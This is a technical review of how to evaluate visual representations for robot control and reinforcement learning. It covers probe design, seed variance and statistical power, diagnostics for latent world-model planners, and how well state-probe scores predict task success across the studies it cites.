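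The results for cameras far from the training paths depend heavily on the objects. When cylinders replaced the spheres, the error for these cameras rose to 54.6 degrees for DINOv2 and 67.8 for PixArt-α. Ding suggests that the probes relied on the visible top of the cylinder, which also changes with the camera's height, and all the distant views were from heights the probes hadn't seen for that direction. With scanned household objects, DINOv2's error was 47.5 degrees, slightly worse than the 42.2 for simple measurements. A probe trained on the new conditions might still find the information in the encoder, so this kind of failure shows only that the original probe's rule doesn't extend to them.

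### What a probe report should contain

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, list six standards for probing studies. They include control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, results for every layer and not just the best one, and stability across seeds and data splits. They also ask for causal tests of whether the network uses the information. For hidden states of an environment, a report should let the reader check at least the following:

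- which vectors the probe receives, how many parameters it has, and how the researchers trained and regularized it
- results for a linear and a multilayer probe, with both an absolute error and a correlation or R²
- the number of labelled examples, and the scores with much smaller numbers
- scores for the same probe on control labels, an untrained encoder and the raw pixels, and for a predictor that uses only simple measurements or correlated variables
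- whether the split separates whole episodes, and how far the test states lie from the training states
- the variation across seeds and splits
- where the observations leave the state uncertain, an estimate of the loss that no probe could avoid

Most of these items take little compute because the encoder stays frozen and only small models need training, and reporting two measures takes no extra compute. Whitney and colleagues could compute a full curve of loss against data in about two minutes on one graphics card.

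## Whether a task score measures the representation or the rest of the agent

A policy trained on a frozen encoder is, in a sense, another probe, because it is a second model trained on the representation and its score depends on how well that training goes. The score also depends on the data the agent collects and, for a latent world model, on the predictor and the planner.

LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T is 96% in tests by Maes and colleagues, 94% on the stable-worldmodel platform, 89% in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026), and 84.7% in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. All four use the same encoder design. The scores differ by up to 11 points, which is more than the improvement of about 6 points that Yu and colleagues report for their own model.

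### Luck

Training involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the actions the agent tries. A random seed fixes these choices, so researchers repeat training with several seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed how much the seed can matter. In their most surprising result, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts, they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. None of the papers the team had reviewed used more than five seeds.

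To address the same problem, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended interval estimates and the interquartile mean in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that several widely cited improvements on an Atari benchmark vanished or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty.

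The spread between runs is still large. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained each algorithm 100 times per task and measured the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible range of returns. Over 21 simulated control tasks, this distance averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The spread never exceeded 5% in their supervised learning experiments. On one pendulum task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include the failures. A confidence interval shows even less of the spread, because it describes the uncertainty of the mean and shrinks as researchers add runs.

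A few runs can also agree by chance. On two of the eight tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n ≈ 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

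seeds per model, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning for language models, works this out for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A 5-point gap needs 16 seeds per model, a 3-point gap needs 44 and a 2-point gap needs 99. With that much spread, confirming the 2-point gap between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on the stable-worldmodel platform would take about a hundred training runs of each. Yu and colleagues used six seeds for a gap of 6.3 points with a standard deviation of about six, where the formula asks for 15.

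*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variance as small in its experiments, where agents learn to reach goals from a fixed dataset. The average variances range from 0.0012 to 0.0056, which correspond to standard deviations of 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. That may be small compared with the differences the paper studies, but detecting a 5-point gap would still take 8 to 36 seeds.

Seeds are not the only source of luck. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents to pick up a red ball in a grid world where they see only the cells in front of them. He compared an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, with an MLP, which has no memory. He trained each with the same 30 seeds, tested them on 64 maps, and replayed every trained agent three more times. This let him split the variance of the gap for one seed into three parts:

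V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map) / M + σ²(noise) / (M · R)

Here M is the number of maps and R is the number of times the agent plays each one. The middle term arises because different seeds do better on different maps. The noise term comes from the agent's random actions during the test, and replaying the maps shrinks only this term.

Noise made up 25% of the variance in the final success gap. Detecting a 10-point gap took 11 seeds. Detecting a 5-point gap took 43, and still took 36 when each agent was replayed three times. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task was much noisier, at 76%, and replaying the same weights changed it for eight of the 30 LSTM runs.

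### A memory advantage that was mostly a clock

The LSTM beat the MLP by 25 points in that experiment and did at least as well with every one of the 30 seeds. This could be because its representation remembers where things are, but the LSTM was also about four times larger and could count steps. Counting helps because the episode ends after 32 steps and the reward shrinks over time, so the value of a situation depends on how late in the episode it occurs.

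Reveron-Fonseca then trained new agents for longer and tested them on 64 maps that no agent had seen, giving some of the memory-free agents the step number as an extra input:

| Agent | Success without step number | Success with step number |
|---|---|---|
| Small MLP | 61.9% | 90.7% |
| MLP as large as the LSTM | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| LSTM | 95.0% | not tested |

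He attributes 78% of the gap between the small MLP and the LSTM to the clock, 9% to size and 13% to anything else the LSTM does. A linear probe supports this, predicting the step number from the LSTM's state with an R² of 0.84 after training, up from 0.52 before. He tested only one small task with one learning algorithm, and he added several of the comparisons after seeing earlier results. Still, the original gap was statistically solid, and running more seeds would only have made the wrong explanation for it look more certain.

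### Exploration and the policy learner

In reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own training data. If it never finds a reward, it scores zero with any encoder, so the score can't be used to judge the representation. The PPO agents that earned no points in Montezuma's Revenge are an example. Imitation learning avoids this problem because someone else supplies the data, but it uses a different learner with different requirements.

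Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods…*, tested 14 frozen image encoders on 21 simulated robot tasks with three ways of learning a policy:

- In reinforcement learning, the agent maximized the task's own reward.
- In behaviour cloning, the policy learned to copy the actions in expert demonstrations.
- With a visual reward function, the agent earned reward when the encoder's vectors for its own images resembled those for a single expert demonstration.

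Reinforcement learning gave the least repeatable results, even with six seeds per task. The researchers repeated one set of experiments with six new seeds, and the success rate changed by about 25 points for R3M, an encoder trained on videos of people for use in robotics. Another encoder, CLIP, scored about 20 points higher than MoCo v3, but the estimated probability that CLIP was better was only 40–60%. Hu and colleagues' rankings also changed from one simulator to another. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for a substitute for reinforcement learning evaluations because the results vary and the experiments take a lot of computation.

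The two imitation methods were more consistent, but they produced different encoder rankings. R3M was the best encoder for behaviour cloning across the 21 tasks, but the second worst with a visual reward function, with a success rate of 25%. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, had a success rate near zero with that reward function in all three simulators.

The difference probably arises because a cloned policy has trainable layers that can pick out and reweight useful features, while a visual reward function compares the vectors as they are. When Hu and colleagues compared two expert demonstrations of the same task, MAE's vector for an image in one was about equally similar to the vectors for nearly all the images in the other, so the reward couldn't show whether the agent was making progress. A latent planner that uses the distance to a goal vector also needs distances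 that reflect progress.

Hu and colleagues recommend the two imitation methods for evaluation because their results are more reliable. Chance affects these results less, but the two methods would still consistently give opposite answers about whether R3M is a good encoder.

Even the true state is not always the best input for a policy learner. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) found that policies trained on features from ordinary image datasets could match or beat policies trained on the true state. An image of the scene can hardly contain more information about the task than the true state, so where policies trained on image features do better, the features are presumably easier for the learner to use.

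### Freezing and fine-tuning

The score also depends on whether the encoder keeps learning along with the policy. In *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, Arnold and Sha (2023) studied a simple game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle. The best policy is to move right and jump exactly 14 pixels before the obstacle. They trained an agent on 70 versions of the game, then moved its encoder to a new agent that had to learn 70 other versions.

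With the encoder frozen, the new agent did worse than one that learned everything from scratch. But a linear model on the same frozen vectors predicted the best action with 100% accuracy, and the distance to the obstacle with a mean squared error of 0.94, or about one pixel. A very simple policy on this encoder could therefore have played perfectly, but PPO failed to find it. An evaluator who saw only the agent's score might wrongly conclude that the encoder had lost the obstacle's position.

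Fine-tuning fixed the problem without adding much information, as the distance error only fell to 0.79. The arrangement of the vectors changed more. In the frozen representation, an average of 91.4% of a game state's five nearest neighbours required the same action as that state, compared with 98.8% after fine-tuning. Arnold and Sha suggest that this makes it easier for PPO to tell the two actions apart.

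Freezing also failed on simulated robot control tasks, where the pretrained encoder did no better than one trained from scratch. It worked well only in the third setting, navigation through photorealistic buildings, where a frozen encoder trained on photographs beat one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning added nothing there, but that comparison is less informative than it seems because the hyperparameter search had chosen the smallest learning rate available for the encoder, one millionth, so the "fine-tuned" encoder barely changed. A paper that reports fine-tuned scores should therefore also report the encoder's learning rate.

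### The matched-candidate test

A latent world model has no policy to train, but its success rate depends on a predictor and a planner as well as the encoder. Min and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing the term that prevents LeWorldModel's encoder from collapsing. The model's prediction error fell to about two millionths, and its success on Push-T fell from 92% to 2%. But success only fell from 74% to 48% in Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube, and from 88% to 40% in Two-Room. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes. We can't tell from the success rate whether the tiny remaining differences between vectors still guided the planner or many of these episodes need little guidance.

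To find out where a model goes wrong, they test the stages separately, on the same actions:

1. Restore the simulator to one exact physical state, including speeds and contacts.
2. Run 300 different action sequences from that state, and record where each one really ends. The sequences come from the last round of LeWorldModel's planner.
3. Score each sequence the way the planner does, by the distance from the predicted final vector to the goal vector: P = ‖ẑ − g‖².
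4. Score it again with the encoding of the real final image in place of the prediction: E = ‖z − g‖².
5. Calculate how far the real final state is from the goal in physical terms, and compute the rank correlation of each score with this error.

On Push-T, the physical error is the larger of two numbers, the block's position error divided by 20 units and its angle error divided by 20 degrees. A value below 1 therefore satisfies the looser success criterion. The averages for LeWorldModel over 64 starting states per task were:

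| Task | Rank correlation, predicted outcomes (P) | Rank correlation, real outcomes (E) | Gain, with adjusted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 | 0.511 (0.449 to 0.574) |
| Push-T | 0.193 | 0.631 | 0.438 (0.319 to 0.556) |
| Two-Room | 0.060 | 0.300 | 0.241 (0.018 to 0.448) |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.013 (−0.095 to 0.122) |

Both scores use the same encoder, goal and distance measure, so the gain must come from replacing predictions with real outcomes. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a pose, the encoder's distances rank the real outcomes almost perfectly, and the predictor's errors make the ranking worse. On Push-T, the predictor's errors also account for much of the lost score, but a perfect predictor would still only reach 0.631, so the rest of the loss comes from the encoder or the distance measure.

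On Cube, by contrast, the order of the sequences has almost nothing to do with how close the block is to its goal, even with real outcomes. The same is true of the four other model families that Min and colleagues tested. This suggests that the problem is the goal cost, which is the distance between two vectors. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that many sequences leave the block in exactly the same place. In a later set of 256 starts, 155 had 300 different physical scores, and the correlations for those starts were still between −0.062 and 0.064. They could not rule out a mismatch between the goal images and the outcome images.

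For the other four families, replacing predicted outcomes with real ones improved both the rank correlation and the physical quality of the best 30 sequences in nine of 16 model-task combinations, including all four on Push-T. Missing input can cause some of what looks like bad prediction. Giving PLDM all the available real earlier frames raised its correlation for predicted outcomes in Reacher from 0.444 to 0.718.

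A success rate could not have separated these cases. With the same LeWorldModel networks, the planner reached the goal in 89% of Push-T episodes and 64% of Cube episodes. These figures do not show that it ranked its final candidates poorly on one task and almost randomly on the other. The ranking may have been weak partly because the planner's earlier rounds had already discarded the worst plans, leaving candidates that are hard to rank.

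A state probe on the encoder would also miss the problem. It isn't applied to the predictor's output, and its weights for the 192 numbers are learned, whereas the planner's distance weights them all equally. The probe in the PhyLatent paper recovered much of the physical state from LeWorldModel in a cube-moving task. The matched-candidate test checks whether the planner can use that information with its own distance measure. The test requires a simulator that can return to an exact state, so it is impractical on a physical robot.

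### Which prediction errors matter

Prediction error is the obvious score for a predictor, but Min and colleagues found that it can point to the wrong repair. For K sequences from one start, let m̂ be the mean of the predicted vectors and m the mean of the real ones. The squared error splits exactly into two parts:

(1/K) Σ ‖ẑⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖m̂ − m‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(ẑⱼ − m̂) − (zⱼ − m)‖²

The first part is a shift shared by all the sequences. The second is error in how the sequences differ from one another.

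Suppose the representation is a single number, the goal is 0, and three sequences really end at 1, 2 and 3. A predictor that outputs 6, 7 and 8 is 5 too high each time, which gives a mean squared error of 25, but it still ranks the sequences correctly by distance from the goal. One that outputs 3, 2 and 1 ranks them backwards, although its mean squared error is only about 2.7. A shift shared by all the predictions can also reverse the ranking, as it does if the outputs are each 4 too low, at −3, −2 and −1.

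The researchers used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time, for four model families on four tasks with 256 new starts each. The shared shift was the larger part of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences gave a better ranking and better top candidates than correcting only the shift. The contrast was especially large for DINO-WM on Reacher in an earlier sample of 64 starts, where removing the shift eliminated 92% of the error and left the rank correlation at about 0.63. Removing the other 8% raised the correlation to 0.84.

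This doesn't always hold. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, the agent carried out the average of the 30 best sequences, and correcting the shift worked better on both Push-T and Reacher.

### Unconfirmed gains in closed-loop planning

Ranking a fixed list of plans better doesn't necessarily make the agent succeed more often, because the planner generates new candidates and replans as it goes. Min and colleagues froze LeWorldModel's encoder and retrained its predictor with six objectives, on four tasks and with three seeds each. They then ran the full planner with three of the objectives on 256 episodes per task.

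On Reacher, one objective reduced the error in the differences between sequences by 8.4% compared with ordinary squared-error training on the same budget. The success rate changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. None of the new objectives produced a confirmed gain over that baseline on any task, though with intervals this wide, a real improvement of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. The baseline was 6.6 points worse on Push-T than the original model, so the extra training did some harm.

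The success rate can also change without any change to the networks. Min and colleagues cite a method that leaves LeWorldModel unchanged and alters only how the planner turns its candidates into an action. The method improved results on Cube, but its effect on Reacher and Push-T is unclear.

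## Whether decoding accuracy predicts task performance

Probe scores and task scores both have flaws, but probes need so much less compute that evaluators would use them alone if they predicted task performance. In their 2022 paper on light-weight probing, Zhang and colleagues objected that earlier work with state probes, including studies by Guo and colleagues and by Anand and colleagues, had not shown that the two scores were correlated, so its practical value was uncertain. Several studies now report both scores for enough encoders to calculate the correlation.

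### A robot finger and a cube

The earliest and largest of these studies is *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021), where "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning conditions unlike those in training. It used a simulated robot finger that has to reach a cube or push it to a target position. The researchers trained 240 variational autoencoders to compress each camera image into 10 numbers, then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on them with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policies received the finger's joint angles directly, so they needed the encoder mainly to locate the cube.

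The researchers also trained small multilayer probes to predict the three joint angles and the cube's position, orientation and colour. They calculated an ordinary score on images like those in the probes' training data, and a "generalization score" on images with cube colours the probes had not been trained on, or on photographs of the real robot.

They tested the policies under similar changes. For reaching, the rank correlation between the ordinary probe score and the reward was 0.45 with the colours used to train the policies, 0.32 with colours used to train the encoder but not the policy, and −0.17 with colours that were new to both. With the colours new to both, the generalization score's correlation with the reward was 0.80, or 0.89 when the researchers penalized large weights in the policy's first layer. A probe can evidently predict an agent's performance in unfamiliar conditions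 well, but only if the evaluator tests the probe in similar conditions.

The correlation of 0.45 is hard to interpret because nearly every policy learned to reach the cube almost perfectly, so it reflects small differences between good policies. For the correlation of 0.80, half of the encoders had trained on images with added noise, which made both the probes and the policies more robust to new conditions. Some of that correlation may therefore reflect only whether an encoder was trained with noise, which an evaluator could determine without a probe.

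Most of the correlation came from the probes for the cube's position and orientation, which makes sense because the policies already had the joint angles.

Träuble and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement helps. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers depends on only one of the true variables, such as the cube's colour. Some measures of disentanglement correlated weakly with reward for colours that were new only to the policy. But disentangled representations also tended to have better probe scores. To account for this, the researchers predicted each policy's success from the five encoders with the most similar probe scores and subtracted the prediction. After this adjustment, disentanglement no longer correlated with success. For colours that were new to the encoder, they found no significant correlation even before the adjustment.

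The generalization score also correlated with performance on the physical robot, where the researchers ran 960 of the reaching policies without further training. They then picked 50 policies with high scores and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. Since all 50 had high scores, this result doesn't show how much selecting by score helped.

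Training a probe took about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy, and a pushing policy took about ten times more than a reaching policy. Träuble and colleagues tested only one family of encoders, but they expect others to show similar trends.

### Reward and action probes on Atari

Zhang and colleagues tried to make probing work in any environment, including those without labels for the hidden state. They trained one linear probe to predict whether the agent receives a reward in the current state, and another to predict which action a fully trained agent would take. Each probe used 100,000 frames from each of nine Atari games.

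They compared these probe scores with the performance of agents that learned to play using the frozen encoders, with 100,000 interactions per game and ten seeds. A reward probe took 10 minutes to train, while one reinforcement learning run took between 8 and 12 hours. Ten runs, one per seed, therefore took roughly 500 to 700 times as long in total as training the probe.

| Pretraining method | Reward probe, F1 | Action probe, F1 | Interquartile mean game score |
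|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Barlow, goal and inverse losses | 52.7 | 24.8 | 0.24 |
| Recurrent with random variable, Barlow | 56.2 | 24.4 | 0.30 |
| Recurrent, BYOL, goal and inverse losses | 62.2 | 26.9 | 0.35 |
| Recurrent with random variable, BYOL, goal and inverse losses | 63.4 | 23.2 | 0.37 |
| Convolutional, BYOL, goal and inverse losses | 64.9 | 22.7 | 0.34 |
| Recurrent with random variable, Barlow, inverse loss | 67.4 | 26.2 | 0.50 |
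| Recurrent with random variable, random targets, inverse loss | 67.7 | 25.8 | 0.83 |
| The same with Barlow targets and a larger encoder | 69.0 | 27.7 | 0.58 |
| The same with random targets and a larger encoder | 70.3 | 26.7 | 0.96 |

The first column gives the type of network that predicted future representations during pretraining, followed by the training objectives. BYOL and Barlow are two ways to train those predictions. The inverse loss trains the network to infer the agent's action, and the goal loss trains it to reach goals. Game scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1.

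Across the nine rows, the rank correlation between the reward probe and the game score is about 0.93, and the method with the best reward probe also has the best game score. But the size of a difference in F1 is a poor guide to the difference in game score. The game score is 0.50 at an F1 of 67.4, 0.83 at 67.7, and 0.58 at 69.0.

The action probe was a weaker predictor of task performance. The researchers report rank correlations of 0.57 with the median game score and 0.39 with the interquartile mean. They say these cover seven methods, but the table lists nine, and the correlations across all nine are somewhat higher, at 0.63 and 0.53. A linear map that predicts an expert's actions only 27% as well as a perfect one may provide little information about an encoder.

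Neither the reward nor the expert's action is part of the hidden state, so these results are stronger evidence for low-compute probes in general than for decoding the state. The agent learns to maximize the reward, so a probe for the reward should track the task score more closely than a probe for something like the position of a cloud.

The reward probe also stops being useful when rewards are too easy to predict. If an agent gets a reward at every step, or if rewarding states look completely different from other states, even a random encoder may score well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that very rare rewards cause trouble too. Other researchers have since adopted their probes. For example, *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses them on a larger set of Atari games.

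### Sliding puzzles

State probes should predict performance best when the task depends on the whole state. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that comes close to this. It is a sliding puzzle with eight tiles on a three-by-three grid, but the tiles show pieces of a photograph instead of numbers. The agent sees only the picture and has to put the pieces in order. Each episode uses one photograph from a fixed pool, so researchers can enlarge the pool to make the images more varied without changing the puzzle.

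In one study, researchers trained 11 versions of PPO and SAC agents, froze the encoders, and trained linear probes to predict tile positions. They compared probe accuracy with the number of steps each agent needed to reach an 80% success rate. The Pearson correlation was −0.81, so agents with more accurate probes tended to learn in fewer steps.

Much of this correlation could come from the size of the pool, since more photographs make both the probe's job and the agent's job harder. An evaluator choosing an encoder needs to know whether the correlation holds when the pool stays the same. From the paper's table of results, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and learning speed is only 0.35 with five photographs. With ten it is 0.90, although four of the 11 agents never reached 80% and therefore tie for last place. (The paper also gives two conflicting step counts for one of those four,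 and using the other one lowers the correlation to about 0.74.)

The low figure for five photographs comes partly from mixing two learning algorithms. The standard PPO agent had a probe accuracy of 96.4% and needed 7.8 million steps. A SAC agent trained with a bisimulation objective had a lower accuracy, 94.3%, but needed only about 1 million. Among the eight SAC agents alone, the rank correlation is 0.69.

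The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Most of these encoders learned along with the agent, and the researchers probed them only after training. An agent that learns quickly for some other reason, such as better exploration, may give its encoder better training data, which would improve the probe score. The study shows that good probe scores and fast learning are correlated, but not that an evaluator could have used a probe to predict which agent would learn quickly.

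### Nine encoders in four robot settings

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*. They used nine encoders that other groups had already trained, so the agent's learning could not affect the encoders. Two were standard image classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT). The others were CLIP, MoCo v3, MAE, two versions of DINO, the robotics encoder R3M and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

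The researchers tested each encoder in four simulated settings. MetaWorld has 50 simple tabletop tasks, and from RoboCasa they used 24 household tasks. The other two settings come from SimplerEnv, which imitates real laboratory scenes, with six tasks for a Google robot and four for a robot arm called WidowX. They froze each encoder, trained a policy that used it to imitate 50 demonstrations per task, and measured the policy's success rate over 100 attempts per task.

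The probes had to predict nearly everything that the simulator recorded about the scene:

- for each object, its position, orientation, size and material
- for the whole scene, the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the pose of its gripper

To probe an object, the researchers averaged the encoder's features inside a box around it in the image, then applied one linear layer. To probe the whole scene, they averaged over the entire image. The simulator supplies the box, so the probe tests only whether the features there describe the object, not whether the encoder can find it.

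To combine these results into one score, they rescaled each variable so that the worst of the nine encoders got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged over the variables:

Sₘ = (1/|A|) · Σₐ (rₘ,ₐ − minₐ) ÷ (maxₐ − minₐ)

Here rₘ,ₐ is encoder m's raw score on variable a, A is the set of variables, and minₐ and maxₐ are the encoders' lowest and highest scores on that variable.

Rescaling each variable by its range across the encoders makes different units comparable, but an encoder's score then depends on which others are in the comparison. Suppose encoder A leads B by 0.5 on one rescaled variable and trails by 0.4 on another. Adding a very poor encoder that doubles the range of the first variable shrinks A's lead there to 0.25, which puts B ahead overall.

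### The rank-violation measure

Besides the Pearson correlation, Dong and colleagues report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which SimplerEnv's developers had used earlier. Let Rᵢ be the success rate with encoder i and Sᵢ its probe score. For each pair of encoders, the violation is

Vᵢⱼ = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the two scores put i and j in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise.

The measure takes the worst violation for each encoder and averages over all N encoders:

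MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ

Suppose three encoders have success rates of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. If the probe swaps the first two, the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or about 0.17. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same for both mistakes, but the second would matter much more to a robot's developer. But the MMRV is always small when the success rates are close together, so its values are hard to compare across settings.

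The researchers compared their probe with six other low-compute predictors. The best on average was "few-shot learning", a small version of the real task evaluation with five demonstrations per task and five test episodes. Another, recommended by earlier work, was the accuracy of a small model that segments the image into objects.

| Setting | State probe, r | Few-shot, r | Segmentation, r | State probe, MMRV | Few-shot, MMRV |
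|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.691 | 0.650 | −0.268 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| RoboCasa | 0.760 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.871 | 0.624 | −0.475 | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.688 | −0.128 | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.113 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.347 | −0.042 | 0.035 | 0.068 |

The state probe had the highest correlation and the lowest MMRV in every setting. On MetaWorld with ResNet-18, it took 4 minutes, compared with 78 minutes for few-shot learning and about 30 hours to train and test a full policy. The correlation persisted when the researchers used a simpler policy network, added two more robotics encoders, or switched to navigation tasks in RoboCasa (r = 0.727).

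They also tested five of the encoders on a physical robot arm, with two tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 100 attempts. The probe scores came from the simulated WidowX setting, so the experiment tested whether a probe in simulation can predict success in the real world. They report a strong correlation, similar to those in simulation. They also compared probe scores with the true ranking of the policies, and found an r of 0.711 with states from the simulator and 0.532 with states estimated from real images.

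### How much nine encoders can show

The success rates are fairly precise. When Dong and colleagues repeated the MetaWorld experiment five times with four of the encoders, the standard errors were at most 0.4 percentage points. The correlation is less certain because it is based on only nine encoders, and another nine might have given a quite different value.

Fisher's transformation gives a rough estimate of this uncertainty. It converts r into a number z that is approximately normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of encoders. For the MetaWorld correlation of 0.691:

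z = ½ · ln((1 + 0.691) ÷ (1 − 0.691)) = 0.850

standard error = 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.408

95% interval for z = 0.850 ± 1.96 × 0.408 = 0.050 to 1.650

95% interval for r = tanh(0.050) to tanh(1.650) = 0.05 to 0.93

So the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to almost perfect. The same calculation gives intervals of 0.04 to 0.93 for WidowX, 0.19 to 0.95 for RoboCasa and 0.49 to 0.97 for the Google robot. With the five encoders on the physical robot, a correlation of 0.71 would have an interval of −0.46 to 0.98, so that test adds very little evidence by itself.

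The correlation is positive in all four simulated settings. Averaging their z values as if the settings were independent gives a correlation of about 0.76, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.89. But the settings share the same nine encoders, so the right interval is wider. The calculation also assumes that the encoders are something like a random sample from a normally distributed population, when they are a selection of well-known models. I think a positive correlation is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

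The few-shot results show how unstable these correlations are. In the main comparison, the researchers tested each few-shot policy for only five episodes per task. They later repeated this with 50 or 100 episodes, which should make few-shot performance a better predictor. On MetaWorld, its correlation rose from 0.650 to 0.885, well above the state probe's 0.691, although the state probe still had a slightly lower MMRV. On the Google robot, the few-shot correlation fell from 0.624 to 0.348. The state probe's initial lead on MetaWorld therefore depended on the small number of few-shot episodes, but the probe is still much faster, since the longer few-shot evaluation took about 600 minutes.

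### Which parts of the state matter

If probe scores predict task success because policies need the state, the scores for task-relevant variables should predict it best. The evidence for this is mixed.

In two of the four settings, a single kind of variable ranked the encoders better than the full state did. On MetaWorld, object size alone had an MMRV of 0.032, against 0.037 for the full state. On WidowX, object orientation alone had an MMRV of 0.032, against 0.069 for the full state. The joint angles and the gripper's pose each also beat the full state there. On the Google robot, the best single variable had an MMRV of 0.038, against 0.023 for the full state.

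The researchers also removed one kind of variable at a time. On MetaWorld, leaving out the objects' positions raised the correlation from 0.691 to 0.733, which is surprising because the tasks consist of reaching for objects and moving them. When they kept only the target objects and the gripper, the correlation fell to 0.615 on MetaWorld and rose slightly, from 0.760 to 0.774, on RoboCasa.

With nine encoders, these differences may be mostly noise. But they could also appear if the probe measured general encoder quality. An encoder that captures images in detail might do well both at predicting lighting and materials and at guiding a robot, even if the robot doesn't use the lighting or materials. The probe score would still be useful for choosing an encoder, but it would be weaker evidence that policies need the decoded state.

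Dong and colleagues also searched all 127 combinations of seven kinds of variable for the highest correlation. The best on MetaWorld was orientation and joint angles together, at 0.870, and the best on RoboCasa was position and size, at 0.854. With so many combinations and only nine encoders, some were bound to fit well by chance. The researchers reasonably recommend the full state instead, because no combination was best everywhere and an evaluator can't search for the best one without already knowing the success rates.

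The average probe score can still be misleading. On WidowX, MAE was the best encoder for predicting object pose and size, which raised its average, but it did poorly on more informative variables, and its policies succeeded less often than expected from that average. Other encoders had success rates too close together for any probe to rank them reliably.

### The best encoder depends on the setting

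No encoder was best in all four settings. The ImageNet classifiers did well on MetaWorld, whose images look like cartoons. The DINO encoders were strong on RoboCasa, where the robot has to locate objects precisely, and R3M was strong in SimplerEnv. Choosing an encoder by a single probe score, reused for all four settings, would have led to the wrong model in some of them, so an evaluator has to run the probe in the simulator where the robot will work, or in one very like it.

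Fine-tuning can also change which encoder is best, even within one simulator. On MetaWorld, policies with a frozen ViT succeeded 65.0% of the time and those with a frozen CLIP 56.2%, the same order as their frozen probe scores (0.706 and 0.616). When the encoders were trained along with the policy, CLIP reached 76.5% and ViT only 68.3%, so the frozen probe scores no longer predicted the better encoder.

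The researchers do report a strong correlation for fine-tuned encoders, but for that test they trained the encoder itself to predict the state, so the score no longer comes from a probe on a frozen encoder. That score may well be the more relevant measure for someone who plans to fine-tune.

### Training encoders to predict the state

A correlation can't show whether encoding the state causes better control. Dong and colleagues tested this more directly by making encoders learn the state. They fine-tuned five encoders on MetaWorld with a combined loss,

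L = L_policy + λ · L_state,

where L_policy trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations, L_state trains a linear layer to predict the simulator's state, and λ sets the balance. The gradients of both losses reached the encoder.

| Encoder | Policy loss only | State first, then policy | Both losses together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 68.3% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 67.1% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| MAE | 64.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
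| CLIP | 76.5% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| DINOv2 | 76.7% | 78.4% | 79.5% |

The combined loss raised success rates for all five encoders, by 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points. Training on the state first and then on the policy alone gave smaller gains. CLIP still did better with the combined loss after longer training, succeeding 81.1% of the time after 30 epochs, compared with 76.9% without it.

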